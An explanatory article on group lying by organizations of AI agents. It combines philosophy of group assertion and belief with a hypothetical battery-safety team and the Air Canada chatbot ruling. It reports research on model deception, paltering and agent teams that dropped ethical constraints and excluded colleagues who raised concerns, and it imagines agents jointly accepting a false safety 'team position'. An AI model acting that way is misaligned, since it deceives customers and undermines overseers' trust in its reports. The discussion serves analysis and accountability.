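# Group lying and collective deception by organizations of AI agents

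## Lies, misleading statements and teams of AI agents

A group lie is a lie by an organization itself, not just by one of its members. People have long accused companies and governments of such lies, and they can now accuse teams of AI agents too. In these teams, several running copies of a language model divide up a job, send one another reports and answer outsiders as a single speaker. In both settings, the difficult question is whether an organization can lie when every member reports sincerely.

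For human groups, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey answers yes. *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn's review of her 2021 book of that title, explains her reasoning that people can authorize someone to speak for them, and therefore to lie for them, but not to believe for them. What a group says can therefore differ from what it believes. One of her examples is the tobacco company Philip Morris and its claim that cigarettes are safe. Suppose a press officer who had seen only reassuring material made that claim in good faith, while the directors knew better. Somebody in the company would still disbelieve the statement. A team of AI agents can produce a harder case, in which no member disbelieves the team's false statement. Each agent has seen one fragment of the evidence and reports it truthfully, and the falsehood becomes apparent only when someone combines the fragments.

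### Lying and its neighbours

A woman is selling a used car with worn brakes. If she knows about the brakes and tells a buyer they are fine, she lies, because she asserts something she believes is false. An assertion is an explicit statement that presents its content as true and commits the speaker to it. If she instead says, truthfully, that a garage had the car in last month, but the garage only changed the oil, she misleads the buyer without asserting anything she believes is false. Deceiving means causing or sustaining a false belief in some non-accidental way, and it doesn't require speech. She deceives the buyer if she disconnects the brake warning light and keeps quiet. If her mechanic wrongly told her the brakes were sound and she repeats this, she makes an honest error. If she has no idea what state the brakes are in and calls them perfect because it helps the sale, she is bullshitting,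 in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word.

Lying and deceiving overlap, but they are not the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats it as an open question whether lying is always a form of deceiving. Philosophers also dispute whether a lie has to be false or whether it is enough that the speaker believes it is false. An earlier version of the entry states that nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. On this view, an organization that keeps quiet about a failed test may deceive its customers without lying to them.

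The same distinctions can be applied to machine output, with some care. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, includes a grading rubric that does not count a wrong answer as deceptive if the model misread an option or miscalculated, unless separate evidence suggests that it tried to mislead. The rubric also excludes open compliance with a harmful request and false answers that the model labels as false. It does count true statements that the model deliberately frames to leave a false impression.

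Bullshit needs its own category because the evidence for it is different. *The Polite Liar* (2025) restates Frankfurt's point that a liar must know or believe what is true in order to conceal it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth. An assessor therefore has to find a belief to establish a lie, but looks for a claim that nobody cared to check to establish bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the idea to language models and sorts their output into empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is the use of partial truths to mislead. Paltering fits awkwardly in that list because it can depend on caring what is true. The car seller told her story about the garage because she knew the truth about the brakes. The two works differ over whether bullshit requires a bullshitter. *Machine Bullshit* treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshitting in Frankfurt's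 full sense, while *The Polite Liar* describes "bullshit without bullshitter", which needs only a process that rewards convincing claims regardless of accuracy.

To define a group lie, philosophers often start from the definition of an individual lie and put a group in the speaker's place. The standard individual definition, according to *Lying and Deception*, is that you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. For a group G, an audience B and a claim p, this becomes the group lie schema. G lies to B if:

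1. G asserts p;
2. G believes that p is false;
3. G intends, by asserting p, to deceive B about p.

All three conditions are harder to apply to a group than to a person. Philosophers define assertion in different ways, and they disagree on whether a group's belief is the sum of its members' beliefs or something more. Several philosophers would drop the intention to deceive, even for individuals. The schema is therefore a starting point, and every part of it is difficult to apply to a team of AI agents.

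### How an AI organization works

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organization as a group of agents that take on different roles, communicate, and work together toward a common goal. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own role, tools and context. The context is the text the model can read when it writes, including its instructions and any messages and search results it has received.

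In a team of AI agents, one agent usually coordinates the others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind, built on the AI developer's Claude models. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent reads a great deal of material and sends back a condensed version of its findings. The lead agent combines the findings, another agent adds the citations, and the user receives one answer.

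Agents share findings through messages. In the simulated consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, managers, specialists and interns emailed the agents on their contact lists each turn, and a communication director wrote the proposal for the client. The communication director is a spokesperson agent, meaning an agent whose output reaches users, auditors or the public on the organization's behalf.

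Agents can use shared storage for information that their messages leave out. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to an external memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic also suggests that subagents save their full results as files and send the coordinator only a short reference. This limits what its engineers call the "game of telephone", the loss of information as findings pass from agent to agent.

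Even agents in a close team have separate contexts. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes a lead, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. A new teammate receives the general project files and the lead's written instructions, but not the lead's conversation history. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes another design that filters what agents see. It divides the work among planners, executors, critics and experts. The agents write code that runs on a remote machine, and only relevant summaries return to their contexts.

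On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent running the lead's model, largely because separate contexts let the system spend more tokens on the problem. The drawback is that each agent has read only part of the information the organization holds. The evidence pool is everything that any agent, log or shared store contained when a statement went out, and the spokesperson agent may have seen very little of it.

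Groups of agents do not reliably use the facts their members hold, even when no agent has a motive to hide them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of four agents to choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The evidence that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while the facts that showed the other option was better were each known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of episodes when the groups ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36% with the other models. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports how agents voted in 120 stories before they had shared their evidence. About 7% of votes went to the truth and more than 75% to "unknown", although the group as a whole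 had enough information to find the answer.

A team of agents can behave badly even when each member behaves well, so an assessor cannot infer the team's behaviour from its members'. Shen and colleagues had human raters judge 74 proposals from the consultancy, some by a single agent and some by an organization running the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. In the transcripts, some agents with narrow sub-tasks dropped constraints that nobody had written into those sub-tasks, and some cut colleagues who raised ethical concerns out of later emails. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy but persisted when the team built a news recommender. OpenAI's models showed differences in only some scenarios. The scores measure harm and ethical standards, not truthfulness, so they leave open how often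 teams say false things.

### Belief and sincerity in a language model

The schema requires a belief, and whether language models have any is disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the sceptical side, arguing that because developers train models entirely to predict tokens, any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens, and its only intention, if it has one, is to predict the missing token. If that is right, an AI agent cannot be insincere in the ordinary sense, and a charge of lying would have to be directed at the people around it.

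Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the philosophical dispute open and test something narrower: whether an observer can predict a model's answers by supposing that it has a belief. They took 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them screening patients for chronic kidney disease, and put every case to the model in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, or presented an equivalent decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a, their rule was

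logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and α and β are constants that they fitted for each prompt. In words, the more strongly the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to order the test. For highly capable models, a z inferred from one kind of answer put the answers of the other kind in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, one direct request for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power.

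Another of Smolin and Wilder's results matters more for teams. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then questioned each line of reasoning separately. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on what that instance had already written. Two agents that run on the same model can thus hold different beliefs, in this predictive sense, so questioning the spokesperson agent is a poor way to learn what another agent believed. However, the experiments covered single yes-or-no questions, not long jobs with many messages from other agents. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

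An assessor can work without settling that dispute by treating an agent as sincere if it reports only what its own context and internal states support as true. If the logs survive, someone can read the context afterwards. Researchers look for signs of what the model treats as true in its internal states, the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer. Repeated questioning gives indirect evidence. If an agent's context records two failed tests and it reports none, the report contradicts the context, and the assessor must find out whether the agent misread the file or misreported what it had read. If the failures appear only in another agent's log, the agent that reports none is wrong but may be sincere.

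### The battery team

In a hypothetical case, a home battery manufacturer uses a team of AI agents to answer customers' safety questions. The software firm that built the team's structure is the designer. The manufacturer is the operator, because it deploys the team and benefits from what the team tells customers. Three testing agents cover charging, heat, and drops. Each writes its full measurements to a shared store and sends a report of a few lines to a summary agent, which condenses the three reports into one page. A spokesperson agent answers customers, and that page is all it reads about the tests.

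One week the charging agent logs that the fast charger warms the battery to 52 °C. This exceeds no limit on its task sheet, and the agent reports that fast charging works without faults. The heat agent logs that 2 of 40 batteries leaked hot gas after several hours at 50 °C. Its task sheet covers only temperatures up to 45 °C, so it truthfully reports no faults in that range. The drop agent finds no faults. The summary page lists no faults in charging, in heat up to 45 °C, or in drops. A customer then asks whether the battery is safe to fast-charge overnight, and the spokesperson agent says it is.

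The two log entries together show that the answer is false, and no agent has read both. As the story stands, honest error seems the natural verdict. But suppose that someone at the manufacturer set the 45 °C limit because of an earlier leak, or that the designer had trained the summary agent to favour pages that led to sales. Every report could read exactly as before, and the verdict might change. An assessor who begins with nothing but the spokesperson agent's answer can take the questions in this order:

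1. Did the team assert that the battery is safe, or only suggest it?
2. What did the team, as a team, believe when the answer went out?
3. If every agent was sincere, can the answer still be a lie?
4. Did anyone choose which true results to pass on in order to mislead?
5. Could the deception have arisen without any agent intending it?
6. Did the agents miss the leak because of an ordinary division of work, or did someone arrange their ignorance?
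7. Did any agents coordinate in secret?
8. Are the logs themselves true?
9. How honest is the whole system under test?
10. Who answers for the statement: the agents, the designer or the operator?

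## Deciding whether the organization asserted anything

When the spokesperson agent answers that the battery is safe to fast-charge overnight, the organization has lied only if it asserted this. Whether it did depends on what makes a statement a group's own, and on whether a language model can make statements at all or only produces text for the people who deployed it.

### When a group makes an assertion

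Philosophers largely agree that a group can assert something in two ways. Its members can do it together, as when two scientists publish an article or demonstrators shout a slogan in unison. Or a spokesperson can do it for them, as when a press office issues a company's statement. Lackey defines both in terms of what people intend to convey:

- In a collective assertion, the members coordinate their acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey p together through those acts.
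- In a proxy assertion, a spokesperson reasonably intends to convey p, has the authority to convey information in the domain to which p belongs, and speaks by virtue of that authority as the group's representative.

The battery team's answer can only be a proxy assertion, not a collective one, because the testing agents wrote their reports for the summary agent and did not know that a customer would ask about overnight charging. The case would be different if the three of them had drawn up a joint safety certificate.

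A spokesperson doesn't have to belong to the group. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Lackey's book, Ball gives the example of a company that hires a lawyer to set out its legal position. The company asserts what the lawyer says, even though none of its members asserts it. An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide whether the spokesperson agent is a member of the manufacturer's organization or a tool it uses.

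Ball also reports Lackey's distinction between a rogue and a bad spokesperson. A rogue has no authority to speak for the group, so the group can disavow the statement as one it never made. A bad spokesperson has that authority but says something the group disagrees with, so the group must retract it. The manufacturer could therefore disavow an email that the drop-testing agent somehow sent to a customer, but it would have to retract a wrong answer from the spokesperson agent it had placed in the chat window.

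The philosopher Neri Marsili objects that Lackey's definitions cover too much, because people intend to convey many things that they never assert. He imagines a company, Nicotella, whose new e-cigarette has a battery that can explode if it overheats. The board hides the problem and tells its marketing staff to make claims only about the smoke. The staff truthfully advertise the smoke as safe, and the board intends customers to conclude that the whole product is safe. Under Lackey's definition, the company asserted that conclusion and so lied. Marsili thinks Nicotella misled its customers without lying.

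Advice can also imply something false without asserting anything. Marsili's second invented company advises customers, on its conditioner label, to use the conditioner with the company's own shampoo, although it knows that this has no advantage.

The battery manufacturer could easily be in Nicotella's position. Suppose the spokesperson agent had answered, "Our charging tests found no faults." This answer would have been true, and the customer would probably have taken it as a yes. The customer could accuse the manufacturer of misleading people, but hardly of lying.

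Marsili's smaller objection to Lackey's domains is that a spokesperson's authority can depend on more than the topic. A company might let a lawyer speak for it only at weekends, when the usual legal team is away, or only if the lawyer does not contradict its earlier statements. He therefore asks instead whether the spokesperson had the authority to make a particular statement for the group in that context. An AI spokesperson's instructions can contain similar limits, which customers usually cannot see.

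### Commitment instead of intention

Deborah Tollefsen, another philosopher of groups, starts from commitment. In her view a group asserts p only if it is committed to the truth of p, which means that it owes reasons for p to anyone who challenges it. This is a necessary condition and not a full definition. Marsili extends it into one. For him, a speaker asserts p by

1. uttering an expression with the content p,
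2. thereby presenting p as true, and
3. undertaking a commitment to p.

The first clause excludes anything the speaker only implies, so Nicotella did not assert that its product is safe. The second is needed because someone might take responsibility for a claim without communicating that it is true. In the third, Marsili keeps Tollefsen's duty to give reasons and adds liability to social sanctions. If p turns out to be false, others may criticize the speaker and trust the speaker less.

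Marsili then adapts the definition to groups. In a collective assertion, the members coordinate their acts so that together they intentionally satisfy all three clauses. A proxy assertion has two conditions:

- (a) the spokesperson satisfies the three clauses on the group's behalf;
- (b) the spokesperson has the authority to undertake the commitment for the group, and undertakes it by virtue of that authority.

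The battery answer meets most of these conditions. The agent was asked about fast-charging overnight and replied "Yes, it is safe", which states the claim explicitly and presents it as true. The agent also had the authority to answer, because the manufacturer deployed it to answer safety questions. It is unclear whether a language model can undertake a commitment on anyone's behalf.

### Whom a spokesperson commits

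Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains a spokesperson's power through status functions, which are functions a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has them. For example, any object that chess players can tell apart from the other pieces can be a rook if both players treat it as one. Similarly, a spokesperson's words commit the principal (the person or group she represents) because the principal has authorized her and the audience accepts the practice. The principal may be asleep or even dead when the spokesperson speaks. The spokesperson may privately disbelieve the statement without lying, because the charge of insincerity falls on the principal.

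On this deflationary account, a group can have a spokesperson without being an agent in its own right. When a chess club chooses someone to announce a tournament, several people jointly authorize one speaker and commit themselves to treating what the speaker says as settled when they make plans. On Ludwig's view, the announcement is sincere if they are jointly committed to acting in line with it, whatever each of them privately thinks.

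Lackey objects that acceptance cannot matter this much. The officers of a sexist police department might refuse to accept the woman appointed to speak for it, yet she would still be its spokesperson. Ludwig replies that the appointment rests on the whole legal system, which a few dissenters cannot undo. The same reply applies to a customer who thinks that a chatbot's answers never count as the company's word. One person's refusal makes no difference if companies and customers generally treat the answers that way.

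Ludwig writes about human spokespersons, who must act intentionally in that role. If an AI agent cannot act intentionally, it cannot be a spokesperson in his sense. Its output might still have a status function, as a banknote does, if the company and its customers accept it as the company's word.

His account also helps to identify who made the assertion. The manufacturer, rather than the agents in the battery team, appointed the spokesperson agent. The manufacturer can also act on the answer, for instance by paying for damage when a customer has relied on it. So the answer commits the manufacturer. It is the team's own assertion only in a weaker sense, if the other agents treat it as settled in their later work. An assessor who writes that "the organization" asserted something should say whether that means the manufacturer or the team.

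One remaining difficulty is that nobody at the manufacturer wrote or approved the answer. Human spokespersons also improvise, and Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters who put a principal's views into words. He concedes that a principal cannot have intended the exact words of a reply to an unforeseen question, and observes that a spokesperson's freedom puts some distance between the principal and what the spokesperson says. An AI spokesperson improvises almost every sentence, so its operator is always tempted to use that distance as an excuse.

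### Whether an AI agent can assert

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the reasons for thinking that chatbots can assert. Developers fine-tune them to be informative, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Their output also seems to come in different modes, since people complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact but not when it writes one into a short story they asked for. And chatbots largely behave as we expect of someone who has made a claim, defending it when challenged and withdrawing it when it turns out to be unsupported.

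Williams and Bayne list four objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions: they may not understand what they say, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to track what their audience thinks, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) pursue the last objection in *AI assertion*. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second.

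Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions, as Williams and Bayne report it, sets three conditions. The audience must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that the complaints are a sanction or that the thermometer asserts anything. They argue that current chatbots also fail the third condition, because there is little reason to think that they are conscious or care about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* takes a more sceptical view, arguing that without the right intentions the output has no literal meaning, in which case it would fail even Marsili's first clause.

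Other philosophers hold that machines relay the assertions of the people behind them. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy whole wheat flour. She chooses the bag and decides what to say, but he is responsible for the purchase. Similarly, a machine can compose the content of a message, but the message counts as a statement or a promise because of the person or company that deployed the machine. Nickel also allows for a kind of insincerity by design, as when a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops.

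Williams and Bayne raise two objections to this proxy view. The first is that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal, since no human had a direct part in producing the particular sentence. The second, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. If the proxy only passes words on, like someone reading from a script, it is only a conduit. Arora, who defends the proxy view, seems to accept this and counts talking clocks as proxies too. But if the proxy interprets what its principal thinks, it makes its own assertions about the principal's beliefs, and so needs the mental capacities in dispute.

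The first problem hardly affects the battery team, because the manufacturer is an obvious principal. The dilemma is more serious, because the spokesperson agent composes its answers. But the dilemma concerns what the agent is doing, while an assessor mainly needs to know whether the manufacturer has committed itself. The manufacturer can do that by adopting the output of a system that asserts nothing itself. Williams and Bayne mention an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department implicitly endorses the traffic fines that its AI system issues.

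Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots perform a lesser speech act, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is not clearly asserting that she went to the zoo, but she partially has some of the capacities that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne place chatbots in the same in-between region, without claiming that they resemble toddlers in other ways. For an assessor, the proposal is most useful for messages inside the team, where one agent informs another and no human has endorsed what it says.

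The proxy view may also be incomplete. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments made in speech hold between the parties to a conversation, so assigning responsibility to a chatbot's owner does not fully close the gap. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The customer who asks about the battery therefore needs to know whether the manufacturer accepts responsibility for the answer, and some operators try to avoid doing so.

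### The Air Canada ruling

Nickel described such an attempt in advance. He imagined an airline whose automated system sells tickets without accounting for a recent price rise. The airline then claims that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided a real case of this kind, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong, and another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to, said the reduction was not available after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.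 The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

In Lackey's terms, Air Canada tried to disavow a statement that it could only retract. The page with the correct information did not help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another. The ruling is limited as evidence because it comes from a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also found negligent misrepresentation, which does not require anyone to have lied, so it did not need to decide whether a chatbot can assert or what the airline believed. Still, the ruling shows that an operator can be answerable for its system's words while the philosophical dispute remains unresolved.

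### Six outputs of the battery team

A team of agents produces much more than answers to customers. The table applies Marsili's clauses to six outputs, with the manufacturer as principal. The log entry comes from the case described earlier, and the wording of the other five is invented to add detail to that case.

| Output | Example | Who is committed, and to whom | What a disclaimer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
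| Customer answer | "Yes, it is safe to fast-charge overnight." | The manufacturer, to the customer | "AI can make mistakes" changes little; "at up to 45 °C" narrows the claim |
| Message between agents | "Fast charging works without faults." | At most the charging agent, to the summary agent | "Preliminary" warns the recipient to check first |
| Log entry | "Battery at 52 °C during fast charge" | At most the charging agent, to readers of the log; also the manufacturer, to an inspector, if it submits the log as its test record | "Unverified" narrows the claim to what the agent recorded |
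| Database status field | "Fast charging: passed", which a retailer's website reads automatically | The manufacturer, to the retailer | A definition such as "passed at up to 45 °C" changes what the value means |
| Dashboard number | "Open safety faults: 0", on a public page | The manufacturer, to visitors | A date or temperature range beside the number narrows the claim |
| Draft never sent | "We cannot confirm that overnight charging is safe." | Nobody | Nothing, unless someone sends the draft |

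Entries marked "at most" depend on whether AI agents can assert anything. If they can assert or proto-assert, the charging agent has told the summary agent something and can be right or wrong in doing so. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, it has asserted nothing, and these entries should read "nobody". The manufacturer has the same commitments either way, as long as it can adopt words that a machine composed.

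A disclaimer can affect different parts of the definition. Adding "at up to 45 °C" changes the content. Marking a reply as a sample text shows that nobody is presenting it as true. A notice that the agent handles only deliveries and returns removes its authority to speak about safety, at least if customers see the notice in time. The notice is a weaker defence if the manufacturer lets the agent go on answering safety questions for months. A general warning about errors does none of these things, because any speaker may be wrong and the manufacturer still offers the answer for the customer to rely on.

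Not every internal message is the organization's word, though it is common to treat it that way. Suppose an assessor searches the agents' mailboxes and finds that one agent called fast charging safe and another called its safety doubtful. These messages don't show that the manufacturer contradicted itself or lied, because neither agent had the authority to commit the manufacturer and neither was addressing anyone outside the team. Agents that check each other's work will routinely send conflicting messages.

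A message's status can change later, though. If the manufacturer attaches the charging agent's report to an application for a safety certificate, it adopts the report and becomes answerable to the certifier for its contents. Who deserves blame for a falsehood in the report is a separate question. The unsent draft is never adopted, so it is not an assertion to the public. It may still be valuable evidence of what the team took to be true when the customer got a different answer.

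An organization can also assert something without using prose. Ludwig's example is the sexton who hung one lantern in Boston's North Church to inform Paul Revere that the British were coming by land. The lantern worked because both men knew what it meant. A status field works the same way when the manufacturer and the retailer have agreed on what its values mean. If an agent sets the field to "passed" and the retailer's website then labels the battery as safe for fast charging, the manufacturer has told the retailer something, although no agent wrote a sentence. An assessor who reads only the chat transcripts will miss this assertion. A false entry in a billing record, like the one at the simulated company Helios, can escape notice for the same reason.

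A value in a database is not an assertion by the manufacturer if nobody outside the team reads the field or nobody has fixed what it means. The assessor also has to read the field's label as literally as a sentence. "Open safety faults: 0" states that the team has no unresolved fault on its list, which is true because no agent ever entered the leaks as a fault. A visitor will probably conclude that the battery is safe, but the manufacturer has not asserted that, just as Nicotella did not assert that its e-cigarette would not explode.

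## Establishing what the organization believed

Under the group lie schema, an organization that asserted something false lied only if it believed the assertion was false. Asking the organization what it believes doesn't settle the question, because the answer comes from another spokesperson. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of group belief, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. These accounts all concern human groups, and applying them to AI agents means treating an agent as a believer at least in the predictive sense that Smolin and Wilder tested.

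### Three agents and two parts

Suppose the battery manufacturer adds a panel of three inspection agents. A battery is safe if and only if its cell and its casing both pass, and all three agents know this. Each reads the test data and reaches its own judgments. The company then publishes the statement "This battery is safe."

| | Does the cell pass? | Does the casing pass? | Is the battery safe? |
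|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No agent contradicts itself, but the majority does. It holds that both parts pass and that the battery is unsafe.

On the simplest summative account, a group believes whatever a substantial majority of its members believe. If two out of three is enough, the company asserted something it disbelieved. On a premise-based account, associated with Philip Pettit, the group adopts the majority view on each premise and accepts the conclusion that follows. On that account, the company believed the battery was safe, so its statement was sincere even though only one agent agreed with it.

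*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) discusses Lackey's example of a tobacco company with three directors. One thinks that smoking causes emphysema, another lung cancer and the third heart disease, and each rejects the other two dangers. All three therefore believe smoking is unsafe, but a majority of two rejects each specific danger. If the company announces that smoking is safe, Lackey thinks it lies. On a premise-based account, which derives the company's belief from the majority view on each danger, the announcement is sincere.

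Voting on premises still helps a group give reasons for its decisions. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. If they vote on the outcome, they grant a retrial by 2 to 1 even though they reject each ground for it by 2 to 1, which would be embarrassing for a court that has to explain its decisions.

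Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. As Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, explains, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected propositions while it also

- accepts any complete and consistent set of judgments from each member,
- gives every member equal weight, and
- settles each proposition only by the members' judgments of that proposition.

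The premise-based rule gives up the last of these, because it settles whether the battery is safe by counting votes about its parts. A group can therefore reach judgments that few or none of its members hold. List and Pettit conclude that such a group controls its own judgments and is an agent in its own right.

Moen accepts the proof but rejects the conclusion, because individuals still control the outcome. Whoever sets the agenda can determine the verdict, since the panel answers no if it votes only on whether the battery is safe and yes if it votes on the parts. Members can also vote strategically. If Agent B voted against the cell, contrary to its own judgment, the premise-based rule would produce the verdict B wanted. For Moen, a group agent is a useful fiction, either a shorthand for what individuals do or a model for predicting it.

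The part of this argument about agenda control applies to AI teams better than the part about strategic voting. A designer who writes the panel's voting rule has exactly the power over the agenda that Moen describes. But strategic voting means misreporting one's own judgment, which a sincere agent does not do, so most of the control in a team of sincere agents would lie outside the team. A fictionalist assessor would ask who chose the rule and what they expected it to produce.

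### Joint acceptance and the cover story

On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes p if and only if it is common knowledge in the group that the members have each openly and intentionally expressed their willingness to accept p jointly with the others. The members don't need to believe p themselves. In many versions of the account, only operative members count, meaning those with authority to decide the matter. Staff in an Apple store, for example, do not determine what Apple believes.

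Lackey rejects this account but explains its appeal with an example in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press). After hours of discussion, a philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant to its graduate programme, though none of its members thinks so. They all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department calls her the most qualified, defends this view to administrators and recruits her heavily, so it is natural to explain its behaviour by saying that it believes she is the most qualified.

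Lackey objects that Gilbert's account lets a group turn its lies into beliefs by jointly accepting them. In her lightly fictionalized version of the Philip Morris case, the directors all believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. To protect the company's finances, they jointly accept the official position that it is neither addictive nor harmful, and they publish this in the company's advertisements. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes its cover story, so it is only saying what it believes. A team of agents could easily do the same thing. A coordinator could write "Team position: the battery is safe" into the shared memory, and every agent could reply "accepted" after reading about the leaks.

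Lackey makes a similar charge against the premise-based account, arguing that a group could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that nothing in the account allows this. If a group's charter fixes the rule and the inputs are the members' actual beliefs, the group cannot choose the result. For an AI panel, the version history of the code would show whether anyone changed the rule after the votes came in.

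Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, defends Gilbert's approach by denying that Philip Morris lies in Lackey's example. He thinks the company commits an intentional epistemic mistake, and that this is what we blame it for. His diagnosis depends on who has the evidence:

- If the scientific studies are part of the company's own evidence, it fails to update its beliefs on evidence it has. Everyone is entitled to expect at least that much coherence from others.
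- If only the directors have the studies, because the company has jointly accepted that the studies are unreliable or don't exist, its beliefs are coherent. But it lacks evidence that it should have. Schwengerer compares it to a physicist who avoids every talk and article that might contradict his pet theory.

This reply preserves the blame, but it would require an assessor to record a deliberate cover-up as a failure of reasoning. It also lets a company decide what its own evidence is. Lackey criticizes that idea in an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. She imagines that everyone at Philip Morris knows the dangers of smoking but refuses to accept them as a reason for warning labels. She argues that the company still has that reason, because a group cannot choose to be without evidence that its members have.

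A defender of joint acceptance could instead require, for example, that the members believe their way of reaching a position is likely to lead to the truth. Directors who adopt a position for money would not meet this requirement. This seems a better repair than Schwengerer's, because the company would no longer count as believing its cover story. But it makes the members' private beliefs matter again, which the account was supposed to avoid.

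### Members' beliefs and their reasons

Lackey's own account has two conditions. A group believes p if and only if

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe p, and
2. the bases of those members' beliefs, added together, do not form a substantively incoherent set.

The first condition rules out the cover story as a group belief, since the directors did not believe it. The second rules out agreement that rests on contradictory reasons. In Lackey's example in The Philosophers' Magazine, 99 prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them have good reason to believe that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each prisoner, 66 guards believe that he is not. If the group adopted majority views, it would believe both that someone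 is planning an escape and that nobody is.

In the battery panel, whether the company has a belief depends on what counts as a basis. Agent B thinks the battery is unsafe because the casing failed, and agent C thinks it is unsafe because the cell failed. If only these reasons count, they are compatible, so the company believes the battery is unsafe. But B also thinks the cell is acceptable, and C thinks the casing is. If an assessor includes those judgments in the bases, the set is contradictory and the company has no belief about whether the battery is safe.

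*Believing is said of groups in many ways* presents a counterexample to the coherence condition. Eleven tobacco directors all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember that tobacco contains carcinogen A and not carcinogen B, while five misremember it as containing B and not A. The board announces that tobacco does not cause cancer. It is surely lying, but its members' reasons conflict, so on Lackey's account the board had no belief for the announcement to contradict.

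Dunn doubts the condition for a different reason. He imagines security advisers who agree that a foreign country is stable, some mainly because of its economy and others mainly because of its politics. Their reasons are coherent, so Lackey would say that the group believes the country is stable. Yet if the economy worsens while the politics stay calm, it is unclear whether the group's belief is still justified. Lackey raised this problem, among others, against groups with conflicting reasons, but if it were enough to rule out a group belief, few groups would have beliefs at all.

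These objections don't undermine her first condition. An assessor should probably treat conflicting reasons as a warning that the agents agree less than their answers suggest.

### Belief in what an organization does

On functional accounts, a group believes p if its members, rules and practices together make it act as a believer in p would. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few people there think that women's work is worth less. It may make sense to attribute that belief to the university, because it explains what the university does. On closely related interpretive accounts, such as Tollefsen's, a group has beliefs if we can successfully interpret its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

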